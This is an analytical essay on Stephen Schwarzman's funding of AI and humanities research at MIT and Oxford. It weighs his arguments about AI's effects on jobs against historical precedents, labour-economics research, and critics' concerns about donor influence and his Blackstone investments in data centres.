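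The closest he comes to a reply is comparing AI to the electric grid. In the October 2026 interview with Bloomberg Television, reported by 金融界, he said that Edison's light bulb was of little use until someone built a grid, which took about 40 years, and that nobody building it could have foreseen radio or television. He said AI is still at an early stage of the same process. He also conceded that returns take time and that not every early investor will last, according to 星島頭條's *馬雲11年前巴士上一席話 啟發黑石創辦人押注AI 斥百億美元布局數據中心* (2026).

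His answer was reasonable for the question he was asked, which was whether investors were spending too much, but it does not address who gets the returns. It also fits poorly with his 2019 fear about speed. That danger is smaller if AI takes 40 years to spread through the economy. If employers adopt it within a few years, the grid is a poor guide to what their workers will go through.

He talked about social division in the same interview, a few weeks before the midterm elections. He said he had always been a moderate, and he regretted that Americans no longer listen to one another. In 金融界's report, he does not connect this with AI or money.

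The history of the electric grid is more useful than his version of it for understanding how gains are distributed. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered farmhouses. The Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency founded in 1935, made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, which built the lines themselves. Within about twenty years, nearly every farm had power.

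## Why does he think universities should study AI's social effects, and is he right?

The federal government set up an agency to bring electricity to farms. For the problems he expects from AI, Schwarzman turned first to universities. He never gave all his reasons in one place, but his statements from October 2018 to June 2019 add up to an argument in five steps:

1. AI will change work and society deeply. He told the BBC in June 2019 that it would be "the fourth revolution" and would "impact jobs, excellence, efficiency", according to The Western Journal.
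2. People who build a technology tend not to weigh its consequences. The computer scientists who launched the internet thought it was "cool", he said, and "what they forgot were all the negatives".
3. Governments can't do the weighing alone, because most are "utterly unprepared". Hellard, in *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, quotes him telling the BBC that they will "have to rely on great universities like Oxford".
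4. Universities have the range of disciplines for it and are "insulated from short-term market pressures", as Schwarzman put it in the *Washington Post*.
5. Donors and the federal government should therefore pay. He hoped his MIT gift would be a "clarion call to our government", according to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*.

But he wanted Washington to fund mainly AI itself, which leaves donors like him to pay for much of the research on its social effects.

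### Did the internet's builders forget the negatives?

The Pentagon funded the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Three of its first four computers were at universities, and the fourth was at a research institute that then belonged to Stanford. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory. So the people who Schwarzman says forgot the negatives were well insulated from short-term market pressures. In the op-ed, five months earlier, he had named "the early days of the Internet" as a success for universities and government working together.

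Both of his claims can be right. Universities and public money produced an excellent network, but hardly anyone had the job of asking what it would do to newspapers or teenagers. Clever people with time to think won't necessarily ask such questions, so someone has to hire people to do it, as an ethics institute does.

The op-ed's other precedent, the Human Genome Project, fits better. From 1990 its American funders set aside 3 to 5 percent of their budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions. One worry was that employers and insurers would use genetic tests to deny people jobs or coverage. A congresswoman introduced a bill to ban this in 1995, but Congress didn't pass a ban until 2008. Few employers used genetic tests in the meantime, so the delay probably did little harm. But if AI empties an occupation in five years, a law that takes thirteen will come too late to help the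 people in it.

Some people who built new technology did think about its consequences. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician whose work on feedback helped make automatic factories possible, wrote to the head of the car workers' union in 1949 to warn him about unemployment. The next year he predicted a slump that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". American unemployment stayed below 8 percent for the next twenty years. Wiener had the independence Schwarzman values and gave an early warning, but he was badly wrong about the size and timing of the problem.

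Schwarzman was a little harsh in calling governments "utterly unprepared." By June 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles that asked its members to ensure a fair transition for workers. But the principles left each country to work out how, so he was right on the point that mattered most to displaced workers. He was also right that governments would rely on academics. The expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 guidelines on AI ethics included Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford.

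### Philosophers, historians and "bilinguals"

Schwarzman told Forbes that he had been to a conference where a computer was making paintings. It convinced him that AI would challenge people's sense of what is important about being human, and that regulators needed to understand this first. He also had a personal reason to trust the humanities, having studied culture and behaviour at Yale. He said that Blackstone's management committee had all learned to handle ambiguity and change in the same way.

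Suppose a care home can replace its night staff with sensors and a talking machine. An engineer can test whether the system detects falls, and an economist can work out the savings. Neither can measure whether a frightened resident is owed a human carer. A philosopher can't settle that either, but she can show what the two sides disagree about and which rules would follow from each view.

The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* compares this with the way the humanities guided debates on medical ethics. For example, in 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into embryo research. Her 1984 report proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The limit works because laboratories need a licence, but companies don't need one to replace a clerk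 with a chatbot, so a philosopher's recommendations about jobs would be much harder to enforce.

History can provide evidence as well as perspective. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used old census records to study what happened when American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Young women who would once have become operators found other work, but existing operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. This bears directly on Schwarzman's fear about speed, because many of the displaced women did not recover even though total employment did.

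A person has to understand both census records and computing to do that kind of research. Schwarzman and MIT call such people "bilingual". Axios' *MIT is investing $1 billion into AI research* (2018) explains the term as studying computing together with another discipline, and the op-ed gives history and cross-cultural communication as examples.

Bilingual graduates can spread AI as well as study its effects. MIT's *Schwarzman College of Computing Looks to the Future*, an article from August 2021, describes graduates who will help put AI to use in fields such as business, biology and urban planning. One of the College's first shared courses taught machine learning with material from engineering departments and the supply-chain programme. *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing launches pilot to help educators teach AI* (Diehl, 2026) describes a week-long workshop that the College ran in 2026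 to help teachers from elsewhere adapt its AI course materials. A supply-chain manager who learns to use AI well may find that her warehouse needs fewer people. Spreading AI in this way serves Schwarzman's aim of making America more competitive, but it could also speed up the displacement he fears.

### What the money bought

Schwarzman's first gift for the study of AI was small. In September 2018 he gave Harvard Business School $5 million for case studies on what AI means for industries, businesses and markets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Business-school cases usually put students in the role of a manager, so students are more likely to discuss whether a bank should automate its back office than what the clerks should do next.

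The $350 million for MIT came a month later. The cost of the College of Computing grew from $1 billion to about $1.2 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal* profile on Blackstone's website. MIT promised 50 new academic posts, 25 in computing and 25 shared with other departments, and had filled 13 of them by August 2021. It planned to finish the College's building in 2022, but the building did not open until April 2024.

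Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million in June 2019. He added £25 million when the city council approved the building in March 2022, and the university announced another £10 million at the groundbreaking in February 2023. These gifts total £185 million, or about $250 million. The *Wall Street Journal* put the total at more than £190 million in 2024, but the university still gave £185 million in *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025), and its figure matches the announced gifts.

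Most of the Oxford gift is not for AI. The building houses seven humanities faculties, a library, a theatre and a 500-seat concert hall. According to the University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, the institute started with seven philosophers. It had just over ten researchers by January 2023. The *Journal* credits Schwarzman with giving more than half a billion dollars for AI education and research, but that total includes the concert hall.

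His planned foundation would be far larger. According to internal documents the *Journal* obtained, it would focus on AI and education, and he would leave it a "substantial majority" of his fortune. Lake puts that fortune at $47.8 billion. The foundation held $65 million in 2024. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, so one with $40 billion would spend about $2 billion a year, nearly six times the MIT gift. The reported plans do not specify how much would go to studying jobs.

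### Who actually studied jobs

Most of MIT's best-known research on AI and jobs came from outside the College. Reif had set up a Task Force on the Work of the Future in the spring of 2018, months before he announced Schwarzman's gift. The economist David Autor led it with David Mindell, an engineer and historian. In its final report, in November 2020, the task force found no evidence that technology was leading to a jobless future, but found that most workers' pay had lagged far behind productivity for four decades. It recommended more training, a higher minimum wage, better unemployment insurance and an end to tax rules that favour buying machines over hiring people. On taxes, it went further than Schwarzman has. In 2024 Autor and two fellow economists, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, started another programme on the future of work, also outside the College.

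The College's programme, Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing, mostly teaches the people who will build AI. It tries to give them what it calls responsible "habits of mind and action", and it publishes classroom case studies. The 2021 article mentions cases on facial recognition and on maps made from data about people's behaviour. A student trained this way may notice that a hiring program rejects older applicants, but is less likely to learn what happened to the recruiters it replaced.

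The College is not clearly separate from the rest of MIT, however. Daniela Rus, the College's deputy dean of research, co-wrote the task force's paper on AI. The College also took in MIT's main computer science laboratory, founded in 2003, where Neil Thompson leads a group that studies the economics of computing. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues asked when it would pay to automate tasks that people do by eye. In one example, a small bakery's five bakers spend 6 percent of their time visually checking ingredients. That time costs about $14,000 a year, much less than an AI system would. Across the economy, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for such work. Research like this could have improved Schwarzman's 40 percent figure, and it came from a laboratory that was already fifteen years old when he made his gift.

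MIT's most direct help for workers is a newer scheme, announced in June 2026 with Georgia State University and other partners, to train entry-level and current workers in AI through community colleges. MIT News' *PATH to boost AI training and career opportunities for industry-aligned jobs* (2026) attributes the scheme to the Media Lab and MIT RAISE, an AI-education programme.

Oxford's famous study of automation also came before the Schwarzman Centre. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, working at the Oxford Martin School, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The figure measured exposure, but many people took it as a forecast of unemployment. Frey, one of the best-known researchers on the subject, now holds a post in AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, which has moved into the Schwarzman Centre.

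The Institute for Ethics in AI has taken up a narrower question that suits philosophers. Daniel Susskind, an economist affiliated with it, asks in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) what people would lose besides wages if there were too little work to go round. A government could replace lost wages by sending cheques, but that would not be enough if people also missed having a purpose.

### The donor and his critics

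In early 2019, MIT students objected to Schwarzman's business record and political ties, and to the College's launch, where Henry Kissinger was a speaker. That June, Oxford academics and students wrote in an open letter that his money came from "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people", according to The Standard's *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era*. Three months earlier, the United Nations' expert on housing rights had accused Blackstone, one of the world's largest landlords, of driving tenants out of affordable homes. Blackstone denied this.

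Louise Richardson, then Oxford's vice-chancellor, was asked about Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump. She said the university welcomed donors of differing political views and asked whether it should "turn down the biggest gift in modern times", according to The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity*. She had a point, since the money would support hundreds of academics. But the size of a gift doesn't show that it comes without influence, and a university has more to lose if it upsets a very large donor.

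In Times Higher Education's *Oxford’s largest-ever project ‘shows what the humanities can do’* (2025), Daniel Grimley, Oxford's head of humanities, says that Schwarzman was not "interventionist" and respected the university's "red lines" on independence. Grimley's faculties had just moved into the building Schwarzman funded, so he was hardly neutral.

Schwarzman did shape the project, though. Richardson came to him in December 2017 with a plan for a humanities building, and he told her to make it more ambitious. He then proposed the work on AI ethics himself, and Oxford hesitated before agreeing, according to Forbes. Even if he left every answer to the researchers, he influenced what they studied. The subject was a good one, and the philosophers probably would not have had the posts without him.

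He made more demands of his old high school in 2018, when he offered it $25 million on conditions that included a prominent portrait of himself and a say in the construction. Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* mentions the dispute but says there were no such allegations about MIT. The College's publications also show a small sign of independence. In January 2022, months after Blackstone bought QTS, the College published Steven Gonzalez Monserrate's *The Cloud Is Material*, a critical account of data centres' energy use, water use and noise, in its case-study series.

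Nigel Shadbolt, the Oxford computer scientist who helped design the ethics institute, made a different defence. He told the *Journal* that one might expect "the tech titans who really understand this well" to pay for such work, and that "it's a good thing Steve is". This was a strong defence in 2019, because Schwarzman, a property and buyout investor, had less at stake in AI than Google or Microsoft did. It is weaker now that Blackstone has invested so much in data centres and owns part of OpenAI. Most of Schwarzman's fortune is in Blackstone shares, so his foundation could start out with a large financial interest in AI while funding research on its effects.

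Even without Schwarzman's money, universities were never as insulated as the op-ed suggests. IBM had already agreed to spend $240 million on a joint AI laboratory at MIT, which is now part of the College. Forty percent of MIT's 2018 graduating class had chosen computer science or electrical engineering, alone or with another subject, and many of them no doubt had salaries in mind. Federal money also brings pressure, as American universities found when the Trump administration cut their funding. A university with several kinds of funder is safer than one that depends on a single donor or government, and that is a good reason to want public money alongside his.

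### Advice, power and time

Schwarzman told Fox Business that governments, academics and companies should together "referee what gets introduced, when it gets introduced, how it gets introduced". He compared AI with nuclear technology, which governments don't allow to spread just because somebody wants it. In February 2024 he spoke of efforts to create a supranational body to oversee AI, according to Fortune (2024).

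Academics would be the weakest of these referees because they can only publish, while a government can forbid a company to use a program and the company can decide not to buy it. AI is also harder to control than the nuclear comparison suggests. Enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can find, but an employer can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon.

Schwarzman's advice was good, but it may have come too late. He told the Chronicle in 2019 that AI needed to be "explored and developed" before such technologies "just get introduced to the world". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before MIT had finished the College's building or Oxford had broken ground.

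Di Mento makes a similar point in the Chronicle. She writes that the MIT gift was made "a lifetime ago" in the world of AI, and that companies released their products while MIT was still setting up its programme. MIT's careers office reposted the opening of her article in July 2026, but she may have written it some months earlier. She cites a Pew finding, apparently from a September 2025 report, that nearly 60 percent of Americans see AI as a high risk to society.

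The delay matters less for teaching, since students who graduate in 2026 will make decisions about AI for forty years. Research can also move quickly when the data exist. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published a study based on records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. The study came out within three years of ChatGPT's release and covered a group that national figures can easily miss, though it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

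The Stanford researchers needed a company to share its records. Blackstone's 270 or so companies have their own records of whom they hired, whom they let go and when they brought in AI. Schwarzman could ask them to share these with researchers he does not fund, with suitable protection for employees' privacy. This would cost him far less than paying for a building.
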